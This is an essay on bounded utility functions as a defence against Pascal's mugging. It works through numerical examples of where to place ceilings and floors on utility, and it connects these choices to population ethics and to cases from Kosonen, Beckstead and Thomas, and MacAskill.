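Whether any height avoids both problems depends on what the agent wants to value in proportion to its size, and on how small a credence it gives to muggers. If it wants to value lives almost in proportion, to within 5%, up to 8 billion, k must be at least about 10¹¹ on either of the smooth curves. If it also wants to refuse a mugger who asks for $5,000, the equivalent of one life, and whom it believes with credence 10⁻¹⁶, k must be no more than about 10¹⁶. Any k between these limits meets both conditions, and the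 upper limit is 100,000 times the lower. If the mugger asks for $5 instead, the upper limit falls to 10¹³, which is still above the lower limit.

A ceiling low enough to refuse the mugger is too low for people who hope for a much larger future. The critic in the thread supported this point with Yudkowsky's argument that the death of all 7 billion people then alive would be far worse than seven times the death of 1 billion, because it would also destroy an enormous future among the stars. Anyone persuaded by this must value the 10ⁿ lives that the future might hold far more than 7 billion lives. The critic concluded that such a person already has "substantial headroom for Muggings". If the agent values 10ⁿ lives nearly in proportion to their number, the threshold p* for giving up one life is below 10⁻ⁿ. If n is 20, no ceiling consistent with the extinction argument will make the agent refuse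 a mugger whose claim it assigns a probability of 10⁻¹⁶.

The dilemma is mild for someone who cares mainly about the people alive now, but severe for someone who wants the value of the far future to grow in proportion to its population. Its severity also depends on the agent's credences, which the agent can't choose. An agent who gave the mugger a credence of 10⁻⁹ would have to set k at about a billion lives, which is too low to value the present population in proportion to its size.

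Defenders of bounded utility rarely give a figure for the bound. One participant in the LessWrong thread suggested that muggings would fail if the expected utility of common situations was not very far from the bounds. Another objected that an agent with such narrow bounds could not respond properly to rare events, which can matter a great deal. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a blog post defending bounded utility, wrote that a bound at some practical figure looks like insensitivity to scale, while a bound so large that it has to be written in up-arrow notation is indistinguishable in practice from no bound. The blogger replied that the bound was "very far up", above what they hoped humanity would achieve in a good future with superintelligent AI, though probably not wildly higher.

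That answer sets the same ceiling as the argument about extinction, with the same consequence. An agent with this ceiling can refuse Yudkowsky's mugger, who threatens 3↑↑↑↑3 people, because that number is far beyond any hope for humanity. Whether it can refuse a mugger who promises 10¹⁸ lives depends on how large those hopes are. The blogger seems to accept this, and described the post as a contribution to the theory rather than practical advice. If an agent is also uncertain how high its ceiling should be, the highest candidates can dominate its calculations.

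### Small payments and muggers who come back

A ceiling on utility reduces how much a mugger can extract, but never to zero. As Kosonen points out, even a tiny chance of reaching the upper limit of utility is worth something, so for any promise there is some amount that the agent would give up. Since the threshold p* is about s/k, an agent with credence p will give up anything worth less than about p × k lives if the promise is large enough, and nothing worth more.

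With p = 10⁻¹⁶ and k = 10¹⁰, the highest price the agent would pay is a millionth of a life, or half a cent at $5,000 a life. With k = 10²⁰, it is 10,000 lives, or $50 million. With a ceiling, the problem becomes how much the agent would pay, and most people will not mind paying half a cent. No height will satisfy someone who thinks that a rational agent should pay the mugger nothing at all.

Kosonen adds in a footnote that a bounded agent could still lose all its money if the mugger keeps returning with the same offer. At half a cent a visit, the agent would lose $5,000 after a million visits. But whether it should pay a second time depends on what it would get for the second payment.

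Suppose the earlier promise still stands, and whether the mugger keeps his promises depends only on whether he has magical powers. If he has them, the first payment has already secured most of the available utility, and a second payment can add only what is left. After a promise of 10k lives, the remainder is 9% of the distance to the ceiling on the hyperbolic curve and less than 0.005% on the exponential curve. The highest price the agent would pay falls in the same proportion. An agent who foresaw the whole series of offers would pay at most half a cent in total.

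The mugger does better if each visit offers a new chance of a reward. He might announce that yesterday's deal has lapsed, or a million different muggers might turn up, each with an unrelated story. The earlier payments have then gained the agent almost nothing, so it is as far from its ceiling as before and will pay the full price again. The agent can still protect itself by learning from experience. Bostrom's mugger promised to perform his magic the next day. If he came back later without having done it, Pascal would have good reason to lower his credence, and the highest price he would pay would fall too, but a mugger can avoid this by setting no date for delivery.

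Kosonen's own story of repeated offers, a dialogue called *Pascal's Hell*, has much higher stakes. Satan offers to toss a biased coin. If it lands heads, he will create a vast number of happy planets. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for fifty years, and then he will return with the same offer. He can return about 20 million times before the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. In one version of the offer, the chance that the coin ever lands heads is one in a googolplex, a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. Pascal accepts, and humanity almost certainly faces a billion years of torture.

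The refusal threshold implies that a Pascal with bounded utility would accept only if his utility ceiling were about a googolplex times as far above humanity's ordinary prospects as the billion years of torture are below them. An agent with a ceiling of 10²⁰ lives, or even 10¹⁰⁰⁰, would refuse Satan's offer on his first visit.

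## Choosing what to bound: one person's welfare, the world's value, or the utility used in decisions

A utility function whose input is the number of lives saved treats all those lives as alike, but muggers can offer different things. In Bostrom's dialogue, the mugger promises Pascal himself 10¹⁸ happy days and, as Kosonen notes, also offers to help many orphans in the Seventh Dimension. A bound that stops one of these offers may not stop the other, so anyone who proposes a bound has to specify what it limits.

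Let w₁, w₂ and so on be the lifetime welfare of each person, measured in happy days. There are three places to put a ceiling:

- On each person's welfare. The agent applies a bounded curve g to each person's welfare and adds up the results: g(w₁) + g(w₂) + …
- On the value of the world. The agent adds up everyone's welfare and applies a bounded curve f to the total. The result, f(w₁ + w₂ + …), is how good the world is.
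- On the utility used in decisions. The world is as good as its total welfare, without limit, but an agent who chooses under risk maximises the expected value of f(total) instead of the expected total.

Two muggers can test these three bounds. The long-life mugger promises Pascal 10¹⁸ happy days. The orphan mugger promises 50 years of happy life to each of 55 trillion orphans who would otherwise die as infants, which also comes to about 10¹⁸ happy days. Each asks for Pascal's wallet, which is worth one happy day, or 1 Util, and Pascal gives each promise a 10⁻¹⁶ probability of being kept. Without any bound, either promise has an expected value of about 100 Utils, so he hands over the wallet.

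### A ceiling on each person's welfare

Suppose Pascal decides that no single life can count for more than 1,000 happy years, which is 365,250 Utils. He uses a hyperbolic curve that starts with a slope of 1, so that the early days of a life count almost in full:

g(w) = 365,250 × w/(w + 365,250)

The long-life mugger can no longer persuade Pascal, because anything he promises is worth at most 365,250 Utils. At a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, the expected value of his offer is less than 4 × 10⁻¹¹ Utils.

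The orphan mugger hardly notices the change. Fifty years of life count for 47.6 years on this curve, or about 17,400 Utils, so his promise has an expected value of

10⁻¹⁶ × 55 trillion × 17,400 ≈ 95 Utils

and Pascal hands over the wallet. Lowering the ceiling doesn't save him. With a ceiling of 50 years per person, each orphan's 50 years count for 25, and the promise is still worth about 50 Utils. The mugger can make up for any ceiling by adding orphans, because each one adds the same amount as the one before.

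The same formula appears in prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. Kosonen points out that a prioritarian's utility has no upper bound if the number of people can grow without limit. She also describes a mugger who offers a St Petersburg gamble whose prizes are numbers of orphans helped. An agent that bounds only each person's welfare would pay any price for this gamble, however little it trusted the mugger.

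### A ceiling on the total

To stop the orphan mugger, utility has to level off as total welfare grows. Suppose Pascal adds up the welfare at stake and applies a hyperbolic curve to the total, with a scale of 10¹⁰ fifty-year lives, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ happy days. Both muggers promise the same total, so he values their promises equally. At a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, each promise is worth at most 10⁻¹⁶ × 1.8 × 10¹⁴ = 0.018 Utils, so he keeps his wallet.

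The order of the steps is important here. In Kosonen's formula the agent takes each possible outcome, adds up everyone's welfare in it, applies f to that total, and only then averages over outcomes. With W(o) for the total welfare in an outcome o,

EU = Σ p(o) × f(W(o))

If the agent applies the curve before adding up across people, the result is the ceiling on each person's welfare, which the orphan mugger defeats. If it applies the curve at the very end, to the expected total, the result is

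f(Σ p(o) × W(o))

This number also never passes a ceiling, but it gives no protection. Because f always rises, the prospect with the larger expected total always gets the higher score, so the agent makes the same choices as it would without a ceiling and gives both muggers the wallet. In a footnote, Kosonen objects to this version for a different reason, which is that it breaks one of the axioms of expected utility theory. Whether a proposed bound protects the agent therefore depends on where the curve is applied in the calculation as well as on its height.

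### Bounded value or bounded decision utility

In the formula EU = Σ p(o) × f(W(o)), f(W) could measure how good the world is, or it could be a number used to make risky choices, with W itself measuring how good the world is. Beckstead and Thomas separate these two readings. On either one, an agent prefers more welfare to less when outcomes are certain. It also ranks every gamble the same way on both, so its choices don't reveal which reading it accepts.

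The readings differ over how much better one sure outcome is than another. Take the hyperbolic curve with k = 10¹⁰ lives, where saving 10 billion people reaches 50% of the ceiling and saving a trillion reaches 99%. If the ceiling is on value, saving a trillion is just under twice as good as saving 10 billion. If the ceiling is only on decision utility, it is 100 times as good. On both readings, an agent offered a choice between saving 10 billion for sure and an even chance of saving a trillion or nobody takes the sure thing, by 0.5 to 0.495. With bounded value, it does so because saving a trillion isn't good enough to justify the gamble, and with bounded decision utility, because it won't accept a 50% risk of saving nobody even for an outcome that much better.

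This can matter even when there is no risk, if something besides the goodness of outcomes also counts. Suppose someone holds that a government may break a solemn promise only if doing so does at least ten times as much good as keeping it. If keeping the promise would save 10 billion people and breaking it would save a trillion, the government may break it if value is unbounded, but not if value has this ceiling.

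The two ceilings also need different defences. A ceiling on value needs a reason why extra lives matter less when there are already many. Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, started from the observation that many people think an increase in population has more value when the population is small. According to Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, Hurka supported this idea partly by analogy with the way people will work hard to keep an animal alive just because its species is almost extinct.

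The difficulty is that an orphan's 50 years are worth just as much to the orphan whether ten or ten trillion other people are alive. Bernard Williams made the classic case for a limit on the value of extra years in one happy life. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that even this value is bounded, and they find a limit less plausible for other goods.

An agent with a ceiling only on decision utility can agree that every orphan counts equally, but it needs a reason for its extreme caution. Ordinary risk aversion is not enough, because it doesn't require a ceiling. An agent with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility function would rather save 10 lives for sure than take an even chance of saving 9 or 11, yet that function is unbounded. Beckstead and Thomas call the extreme caution "pure" risk aversion because it is aversion to risk in value itself, unlike the familiar kind that comes from money or possessions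 mattering less as they accumulate. They think it would be strange to hold that a much better outcome could not justify a slight increase in risk. A ceiling on value at least explains why an agent would refuse the extra risk, since an outcome near the ceiling can't be improved by much.

Some decision theorists would represent attitudes to risk separately from the utility function. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, the agent transforms probabilities with a risk function r, so a chance p of a payoff y has the value r(p) × u(y). A cautious agent might use r(p) = p². Its credence of 10⁻¹⁶ in the mugger then counts as 10⁻³², and the mugger has to promise 10³² happy days instead of 10¹⁶. If u is unbounded, he can still succeed by promising enough. Since r already expresses the agent's caution, Beckstead and Thomas conclude that a bound on u in this theory is more naturally understood as a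 limit on value.

The two readings may not really be different. John Broome has suggested that calling two differences in goodness equal may just mean that they balance each other in a gamble. If so, there is no further fact about how good a trillion lives are, and an agent who maximises the expected value of f(W) has no basis for adding that a trillion lives are "really" 100 times as good as 10 billion.

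This doubt also affects the input to the curve. If welfare is whatever quantity a person does best to maximise on average, as Broome's approach implies, a person can be risk-averse about money or happy years but not about welfare. Any ceiling on how much happy years are worth to one person is then already part of w, and applying g to w would count that limit twice. A bound stated in happy years can therefore be a quite different proposal from a bound stated in welfare, even if both use the same number.

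A bound on either value or decision utility will do for someone who only wants to refuse muggers. Bounding value seems more natural when there is an independent reason to think that each repetition of a good adds less. Such a reason is hard to find when the good is rescuing people. In that case, bounding decision utility has the advantage that nobody has to count one rescue as less important than another.

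### Theories that limit the value of numbers

Population ethicists proposed limits on how much value extra people can add before anyone wrote about the mugging. They wanted to avoid Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living is better. Total utilitarians, who rank worlds by total welfare, have to accept this conclusion. In *Population axiology*, Greaves expresses total welfare as the number of people, N, multiplied by their average welfare, A. Neither N nor A has an upper bound, so both muggers succeed against a total utilitarian who maximises expected value.

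Average utilitarians rank worlds by A alone. Suppose there are 8 billion people, and the money in the wallet would save one of them, giving that person 50 more years of life. This raises the average by 50 years divided by 8 billion. If the orphan mugger is telling the truth, his help raises the average by less than 50 years, however many orphans there are. His offer is therefore worth no more than saving 8 billion lives by ordinary means, and an average utilitarian with a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ in his claim turns it down.

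The average view doesn't protect against the long-life mugger. Giving Pascal w extra days raises the average by w/N, and taking one day from him lowers it by 1/N. The N cancels, so an averagist accepts the long-life mugger's offer under exactly the same conditions as a total utilitarian. Kosonen therefore describes the average view as bounded only if each individual's utility is bounded.

Variable value theories lie between these two views. They set the value of a world at A × d(N), where A is average welfare, N is the size of the population, and d is a dampening function that makes extra people count for less as N grows. Sider describes the simpler of Hurka's two versions as a graph with a curve for each level of average welfare, on which a world's value is the height of its curve at N. Yew-Kwang Ng later discussed the same formula as "Theory X′".

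Whether such a theory limits how much value numbers can add depends on d. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, require only that d never decreases. This broad definition includes the total view, where d(N) = N, and the average view, where d is constant. They also report that the versions of Ng's theory that avoid the Repugnant Conclusion are exactly those in which d is bounded. Greaves makes boundedness part of the definition, as do Tarsney and Thomas (2020) in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*.

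Dampening the value of extra people doesn't protect against muggers unless the function also has a ceiling. With d(N) = √N, extra people count for less and less, but in a world of 8 billion the orphan mugger can still get the price of saving one life with a promise to about 10²² orphans. A total utilitarian would give in at 10¹⁶. With the bounded function d(N) = N × K/(N + K), his best offer is worth N + K lives, which is 18 billion if K is 10 billion. This figure falls to the averagist's 8 billion as K shrinks towards zero, and rises without limit as K grows, as on the total view.

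A bounded d limits a population's value only at a given level of welfare. Greaves shows that if everyone has welfare ε, no number of people can be worth more than ε multiplied by the limit of d. This maximum grows with ε, so the long-life mugger can exceed it by promising one person more welfare, which can raise A without limit. Hurka's more general version, as Tarsney and Thomas state it, replaces A with an increasing function h(A), which need not be bounded either. So neither version bounds the value of the world without an added limit on welfare or on h.

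In *What should we do about future generations?* (1989), Ng found the Repugnant Conclusion compelling and adopted the total principle for impartial comparisons. He did not recommend Theory X′ as a general account of what is better.

Theodore Sider constructed a different theory, Geometrism, which limits how much value additional people can add without using averages. It ranks everyone with positive welfare from best off to worst off, counts the first person's welfare in full, and divides each later person's welfare by another factor of r, a number slightly above 1. If everyone has welfare w, the total can never exceed w/(1 − 1/r). With r = 1 + 10⁻¹⁰, the ceiling is about 10 billion such lives. But the best-off person always counts in full, so the theory does not discount the long-life mugger's promise. Sider did not advocate Geometrism, which has extreme implications for distribution. Greaves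 points out that if one person has welfare 100 and another has 20, giving them 60 each makes the world worse.

The table shows where each theory has a ceiling.

| Theory | Value of the world | Ceiling on what one person can add | Ceiling on what ordinary lives can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | N × A | No | No |
| Bounded welfare, added up | g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … | Yes | No |
| Average | A | No | Yes |
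| Variable value, bounded d | A × d(N) | No | Yes |
| Variable value, unbounded d | A × d(N) | No | No |
| Geometrism | Welfare weighted by rank | No | Yes |
| Bounded function of the total | f(w₁ + w₂ + …) | Yes | Yes |

### Why limit individual welfare as well

A bounded function of the total stops both muggers by itself. One reason to bound individual welfare too is that people make some choices that affect only themselves. Kosonen observes that fanaticism returns in those choices if a person's welfare has no upper bound.

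Beckstead and Thomas illustrate this with a story in which God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket good for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then to swap that for one good for 100 years that works with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and dies that night.

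Someone whose utility for extra years follows the hyperbolic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 years would make six swaps and stop, holding a ticket for a million years with a 99.4% chance of working. Extra years might be worth less and less to this person, which would bound value, or they might keep their full worth while the person becomes unwilling to gamble for them, which would bound only the utility used in decisions. Even with a personal ceiling, a ceiling on the total can conflict with what is better for each individual.

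The other reason is that an agent who looks only at total welfare doesn't care how many people share it. Suppose it can either give one person a trillion happy years or save 10 billion infants, who would each live for 50 happy years, or half a trillion years in total. With a ceiling only on the total, the agent lets the infants die, because f always rises and the single long life has the larger total. If it first applies the personal ceiling of 1,000 years and then applies f to the sum, it saves the infants, because the long life counts for less than 1,000 years and the infants' lives for about 476 billion.

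## Setting a floor against threats

A ceiling on utility limits how much a promise can be worth, but many muggers make threats instead, like the stranger in Yudkowsky's story who demands five dollars to spare 3↑↑↑↑3 people. An agent also needs a floor on utility to be safe from him however many people he threatens.

Fanaticism has a counterpart for bad outcomes, the view that however bad an outcome is, a tiny risk of some far greater catastrophe would be worse. Russell (2021) includes this in his definition of fanaticism in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*. The proof linking fanaticism to utility without a ceiling also works with the signs reversed, so an agent who maximises expected utility avoids this negative fanaticism only if its utility has a floor.

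### A ceiling without a floor

Let n = 0 stand for the outcome in which the agent keeps the money, gives it to a good charity, and the mugger harms nobody. Negative values of n count deaths. If the money would have saved s lives, paying leads to n = −s. If the agent refuses and the mugger kills m people, the result is n = −m. Assuming that the mugger goes away when paid, the agent refuses when

p × [u(0) − u(−m)] ≤ u(0) − u(−s)

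The left side is the expected loss from refusing, and the right side is the certain loss from paying.

The exponential curve, u(n) = 1 − e^(−n/k), has a ceiling of 1 but no floor. At n = −m its value is 1 − e^(m/k), which falls without limit, and faster as m grows. Take k = 10¹⁰, a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ in the threat, and a cost of $5,000 to save a life, so that five dollars is worth a thousandth of a life. Paying the mugger five dollars then loses 10⁻¹³ units of utility. A threat against 69 billion people has an expected loss of about 10⁻¹⁶ × 1,000 = 10⁻¹³, so the agent pays if the mugger threatens any more than that. This curve is worse against threats than having no bound, since an agent with no bounds who counts every death equally would refuse to pay until the threat reached 10 trillion people.

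The mugger can also demand that the agent let any number of people die, as long as he threatens that many people plus another 37*k*. At the same credence of 10⁻¹⁶, the agent would let a trillion people die to avoid a threat against 1.4 trillion.

The other two curves do no better. On the hyperbolic curve, n/(n + k), utility falls towards minus infinity as the number of deaths approaches k, and beyond k the formula gives positive values, which make no sense. The cut-off line keeps falling at the same rate for ever, so its agent pays when the mugger threatens 10 trillion people, as the agent with no bounds does.

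### A curve with both bounds

A small change to the hyperbolic curve gives it a floor:

u(n) = n/(k + |n|)

The bars mean that the denominator uses the size of n without its sign. The curve is the same as before above zero, and below zero it is a mirror image that flattens towards a floor of −1.

With k = 10¹⁰, paying Yudkowsky's mugger still loses 10⁻¹³ units of utility. No massacre can reduce utility by a whole unit, so at a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ the expected loss from refusing is less than 10⁻¹⁶. The expected loss from paying is therefore at least a thousand times larger, and the mugger cannot reverse this by threatening to kill more people.

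A mugger might both promise a paradise if the agent pays and threaten a hell if it refuses. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by the philosopher William MacAskill that proposes a bounded theory of value, states that an event of probability p cannot change expected value by more than p × (ceiling − floor). On the curve above, that limit is 2p, so the refusal threshold for a combined offer is half the threshold for a promise or a threat alone.

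### Gambling with disasters

The drawback of the floor is that further suffering counts for less and less as the total grows. Suppose the agent must choose between 10 billion unhappy lives for certain and a coin toss that leads either to no unhappy lives or to a trillion. If each unhappy life adds −1 to the total, the certain outcome has a utility of −0.5 and the coin toss has an expected utility of about −0.495, so the agent tosses the coin. It would do the same for any number larger than a trillion. Some people might sympathise with taking a risk for an even chance that nobody suffers, but hardly anyone would take it regardless of how many unhappy lives the other outcome contained.

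Beckstead and Thomas use the term negative timidity for the general attitude that, for some disasters, a slight drop in probability makes up for any increase in size. Suppose that, for some person, the badness of suffering rises with its length along the same kind of curve, with a scale of 1,000 years. Faced with a 99.4% chance of a million years of suffering, they would prefer ten million years at a probability one-thousandth lower.

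Kosonen gives a case in which the trade looks even worse. The outcome depends on the toss of a fair coin.

| Prospect | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| C | Many unhappy lives | One person gets a lollipop |
| D | Vastly more unhappy lives | Two people get lollipops |

Heads and tails are equally likely, so D is better if the second lollipop adds more utility on tails than the extra unhappy lives take away on heads. If a lollipop is worth a millionth of a life, or about half an hour out of fifty years, and k = 10¹⁰, the second lollipop adds 10⁻¹⁶ units. If heads already brings m unhappy lives, utility there is k/(k + m) above the floor, and further unhappy lives can't lower it by more than that. Once m passes about 10²⁶, this distance is less than 10⁻¹⁶, and the agent chooses the second lollipop however many unhappy lives come with it.

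The shape of the curve made little difference to the refusal threshold, but it matters a lot here. With the exponential curve mirrored below zero in the same way, the agent reaches this point at about 370 billion unhappy lives. With a line cut off at −k, it gets there at 10 billion.

Kosonen takes the case from an earlier version of Beckstead and Thomas's paper. On heads, 10¹⁰ or 10⁸⁰ people suffer for a year, and on tails, one person has one or two enjoyable days. Beckstead and Thomas argue there that risk-seeking generally seems more unreasonable than risk aversion, which makes a floor look more problematic than a ceiling. They also see little reason to think that suffering matters less as the total grows. Prioritarians hold that more suffering within a single life becomes more urgent, and some utilitarians hold that its importance stays the same. An agent who bounds only the utility used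 in decisions can agree that every victim matters equally but still takes the same gambles, and Beckstead and Thomas find this almost as implausible.

This is a serious objection because the usual reasons for a ceiling don't apply to a floor. A happy person arguably gains less from their millionth year of life than from their first, but it is much harder to believe that the millionth year of torture is less bad than the first.

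MacAskill's theory, on which near-copies of an experience add less and less value, suggests one possible reason. He imagines a Diverse Hell, where every victim suffers a different torture, and a Uniform Hell, where every victim is a copy of the worst-off victim in the Diverse Hell. If the Diverse Hell is worse despite containing slightly less suffering, then repeated suffering counts for less. MacAskill leans this way but admits that the intuition is less clear than for good lives. Traditional hells such as Dante's are full of variety, but that may be because the punishments have to fit the sins, and Sisyphus's punishment is terrifying partly because it is monotonous.

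Some readers rejected the intuition that a varied hell is worse than a uniform one with the same amount of suffering. In reply, MacAskill's *The Saturation View: responses to the comments* offered a variant with many types of good experience but only one type of bad experience, so that the varied hell is no worse. But if that single type still has a floor, any kind of suffering would make every other kind count for less, so the variant gives up the only reason for thinking that repeated suffering matters less.

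### How deep to put the floor

The Forethought draft sets out three options: a floor as far below zero as the ceiling is above it, a deeper floor, or no floor at all. To compare them, replace the lower half of the curve with

u(n) = −L × |n|/(L × k + |n|)

Here L is the floor's depth divided by the ceiling's height. The slope near zero is the same for every L, so the depth doesn't change how the agent treats small losses. The table uses k = 10¹⁰ and the same lollipop as before. With no floor, the lower half of the utility function is a straight line.

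| Floor | Refusal threshold for a $5 threat | Unhappy lives at which a second lollipop outweighs any number more |
|---|---|---|
| As deep as the ceiling is high (L = 1) | 10⁻¹³ | 10²⁶ |
| 1,000 times as deep (L = 1,000) | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10³² |
| None | Zero | Never |

Symmetric bounds give the best protection against threats, but they leave the agent most exposed to the lollipop case. They also make the worst possible world only as bad as the best is good, so the agent would swap a neutral world for a 51% chance of something close to the best and a 49% chance of something close to the worst. MacAskill finds it natural to think that the worst is further from zero than the best.

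A deeper floor puts off the lollipop case but weakens the defence against threats. If the floor is 1,000 times as deep as the ceiling is high, the agent refuses to hand over five dollars only when its credence in the threat is below the credence that Bostrom's Pascal gives his mugger. With any deeper floor, an agent that gave Yudkowsky's mugger that same credence would pay him.

In MacAskill's theory, a deeper floor also means that some populations of suffering lives are so large and varied that no population of good lives, however large and varied, can make up for them. He isn't sure whether this is a problem. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) starts from principles that many people find plausible and derives the related conclusion that some suffering is so deep that no amount of well-being can compensate for it.

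The result depends on how the theory combines good and bad. MacAskill's theory values them separately and subtracts the bad from the good. If the agent instead adds up everyone's welfare before applying the curve, enough happy lives can always cancel the unhappy lives in the same world, but happy lives in one outcome of a gamble still can't always cancel unhappy lives in another. With L = 1,000, the agent would turn down a 50–50 gamble between a paradise of any size and slightly more than 10 billion unhappy lives.

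With no floor, suffering always counts in full, and the agent never trades vast numbers of unhappy lives for a lollipop. But the agent gives in to any threat that is large enough. And because utility has a ceiling but no floor, tiny chances of the worst outcomes can dominate the agent's calculations. In an extreme example from MacAskill, the agent would prefer a guaranteed billion galaxies of suffering to a billion billion galaxies of bliss combined with a one-in-Graham's-number chance of some very large number of lives just below the level worth living. (Graham's number is far too large to write out in ordinary notation.) Anyone who adopted a ceiling to escape fanaticism has good reason to reject this option.

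### Cheap suffering

MacAskill calls the main problem with a floor "cheap suffering". With a floor, if a world already contains enough suffering, adding a great deal more of a similar kind, together with one life barely worth living, can make the world better. He thinks the strongest argument against his theory is that it struggles with very bad worlds, and he calls some of its implications there "hard to stomach". But he thinks any view that avoids fanaticism must have similar implications.

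He supports this with a choice under uncertainty. An agent thinks the universe is equally likely to be otherwise empty or to contain an enormous amount of suffering already. The agent can do nothing or take an option that adds one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion suffering lives if it isn't. Near the floor, the trillion lives make almost no difference to utility, so an agent with bounded utility takes the option. On the symmetric curve with k = 10¹⁰, and with the barely good life worth a hundredth of an ordinary one, the agent takes it once more than about 10¹⁷ suffering lives already exist.

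The argument covers any theory that has a floor and maximises expected value, but not every way of avoiding fanaticism. MacAskill allows that one could give up maximising expected value instead. One alternative, which Beckstead and Thomas call tail discounting, ignores the most extreme outcomes at either end of a prospect except to break ties. When the probabilities are as large as one half, it tends to agree with unbounded expected value, so it would reject the trillion suffering lives. But near the probability at which it starts to ignore outcomes, it treats a chance of 10⁸⁰ people suffering for a year as no worse than a very slightly greater chance of one person suffering for an hour. MacAskill's claim therefore holds for bounded utility, but it is less certain that every rival has an equally bad problem.

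He suggests two ways to reduce the number of cases in which added suffering counts for very little. The curve could stay almost straight until it is close to the floor, and the floor could be astronomically deep. The straighter curve does not help without the deeper floor. One of his nearly straight curves is x/(1 + x¹⁰)^(1/10). If x is the number of unhappy lives divided by k, and k is 10¹⁰, the second lollipop outweighs the added suffering at about 320 billion unhappy lives instead of 10²⁶, because the curve gets very close to its floor soon after it bends. An astronomically deep floor would help, but it would also let the mugger's threats succeed.

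A curve that approaches its floor very slowly avoids that conflict. The two-parameter curve with a = 0.01 and k = 10⁸, mirrored below zero, has the same refusal threshold as the symmetric curve with k = 10¹⁰, but an agent with this curve doesn't prefer the second lollipop until there are about 10¹⁶⁰⁸ unhappy lives. The drawback is that the agent gives less weight to disasters of a more familiar size. It would count the deaths of all 8 billion people now alive as only about 430 million times as bad as one death, compared with 4.4 billion times on the symmetric curve.

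## Choosing the baseline: why distant and past lives start to matter

An agent who counts only the lives at stake in a choice has the same refusal threshold in an empty universe as in a crowded one. But if the ceiling applies to the value of the whole world, the agent has to add those lives to the background, which is everything of value that the choice doesn't affect. The background includes people who died thousands of years ago and any who live in other galaxies, so the worth of an act depends on how much value the background contains.

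Suppose the background is worth b good lives. On the hyperbolic curve, n further lives add

(b + n)/(b + n + k) − b/(b + k) = [k/(b + k)] × n/(n + k + b)

The part in square brackets is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect the choice. The rest is another hyperbolic curve, with scale k + b instead of k. The other two curves behave differently.

| Curve | Refusal threshold for a price of s lives, with background b |
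|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 − e^(−s/k), whatever b is |
| Hyperbolic | s/(s + k + b) |
| Line cut off at k | s/(k − b), until the background nears k |

With k = 10¹⁰, the hyperbolic agent's probability threshold for sacrificing one life drops from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻²⁰ if there are 10²⁰ good lives elsewhere. A mugger whose promise the agent gives a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ can then persuade it by promising enough. The agent with the cut-off linear utility function instead becomes more cautious as the number of background lives grows, and once that number reaches k, it is indifferent to any further good.

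A good background also weakens the defence against threats. Suppose that giving in to a threat means losing one life. On the hyperbolic curve with a floor, 100 billion background lives lower the probability below which the agent refuses a threat from 10⁻¹⁰ to about 4 × 10⁻¹³. The agent is high on the curve, where losing one life reduces utility very little, and the fall to the floor is nearly twice as long as before.

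### From the average view to fanaticism

This kind of dependence first caused trouble in population ethics, where Jeff McMahan in 1981 and Derek Parfit in 1984 raised it as an objection to the average view. On that view, whether having a child makes the world better depends on whether the child's life will be above the average. The average includes the ancient Egyptians, so a couple would need to know how well the Egyptians lived to know whether having a child would make the world better. Hardly anyone believes that Egyptology bears on whether to have children, and the argument is now called the Egyptology objection.

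*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) extends the objection to choices under risk. It starts from Background Independence, the principle that adding the same sure amount of value to every outcome of two prospects never changes which is better. If an agent's rankings violate this principle, a different history of ancient Egypt could reverse the agent's choice between two policies that have no effect on Egypt.

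Under the hyperbolic curve, the agent's choice can depend on the background. With no background, the agent with k = 10¹⁰ prefers, as before, saving 10 billion people for sure to an even chance of saving a trillion or nobody. The preference reverses once the background is worth more than about 204 million good lives. About that many people could have lived in ancient Egypt over three thousand years. If the good and bad in the rest of history happened to cancel out, the agent would need to know how many ancient Egyptians there were and how good their lives were before choosing.

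The damage is limited when the agent knows the background and the stakes are small compared with k. The curve is then almost straight over the relevant range, so the agent ranks options by the expected number of lives saved, regardless of how the Egyptians lived. If the background is uncertain, it can cause problems even when the stakes are small.

### The distant galaxy

Beckstead and Thomas describe a distant galaxy that may contain many happy lives, but which nobody here can contact or influence. An agent can try to create happy lives in our own galaxy in two ways. The table gives the total number of lives in each case for an agent with the exponential curve, assuming that the distant galaxy, if populated, has 50k lives (500 billion if k is 10¹⁰). N can be as large as one likes.

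| Option | Distant lives exist (probability 0.5) | A separate state (probability 5 × 10⁻¹³) | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50k | 0 | 0 |
| Long shot | 50k | 50k | 0 |
| Even chance | 50k + N | 0 | 0 |

The even chance is a trillion times as likely to succeed as the long shot, and it can create a trillion times as many lives. It seems obviously better. But it succeeds only in the state where 50k distant lives have already brought utility to within e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²², of the ceiling. Compared with doing nothing, the expected gains are:

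- Long shot: 5 × 10⁻¹³ × (1 − e⁻⁵⁰) ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹³
- Even chance: at most 0.5 × e⁻⁵⁰ ≈ 10⁻²²

So the agent prefers the long shot by a factor of about five billion, whatever N is. If it knew that the distant galaxy was empty, it would take the even chance.

On the exponential curve, this reversal begins when the possible distant population passes about 28k, or 280 billion lives. On the hyperbolic curve, it begins only at 10¹²k, or 10²² lives, because that curve approaches its ceiling much more slowly. A slower curve therefore raises the population at which the problem begins, but Beckstead and Thomas show that every timid theory has some case of this kind. They also point out that discounting distant lives would not remove the problem, because the background lives could be nearby and still beyond the agent's influence.

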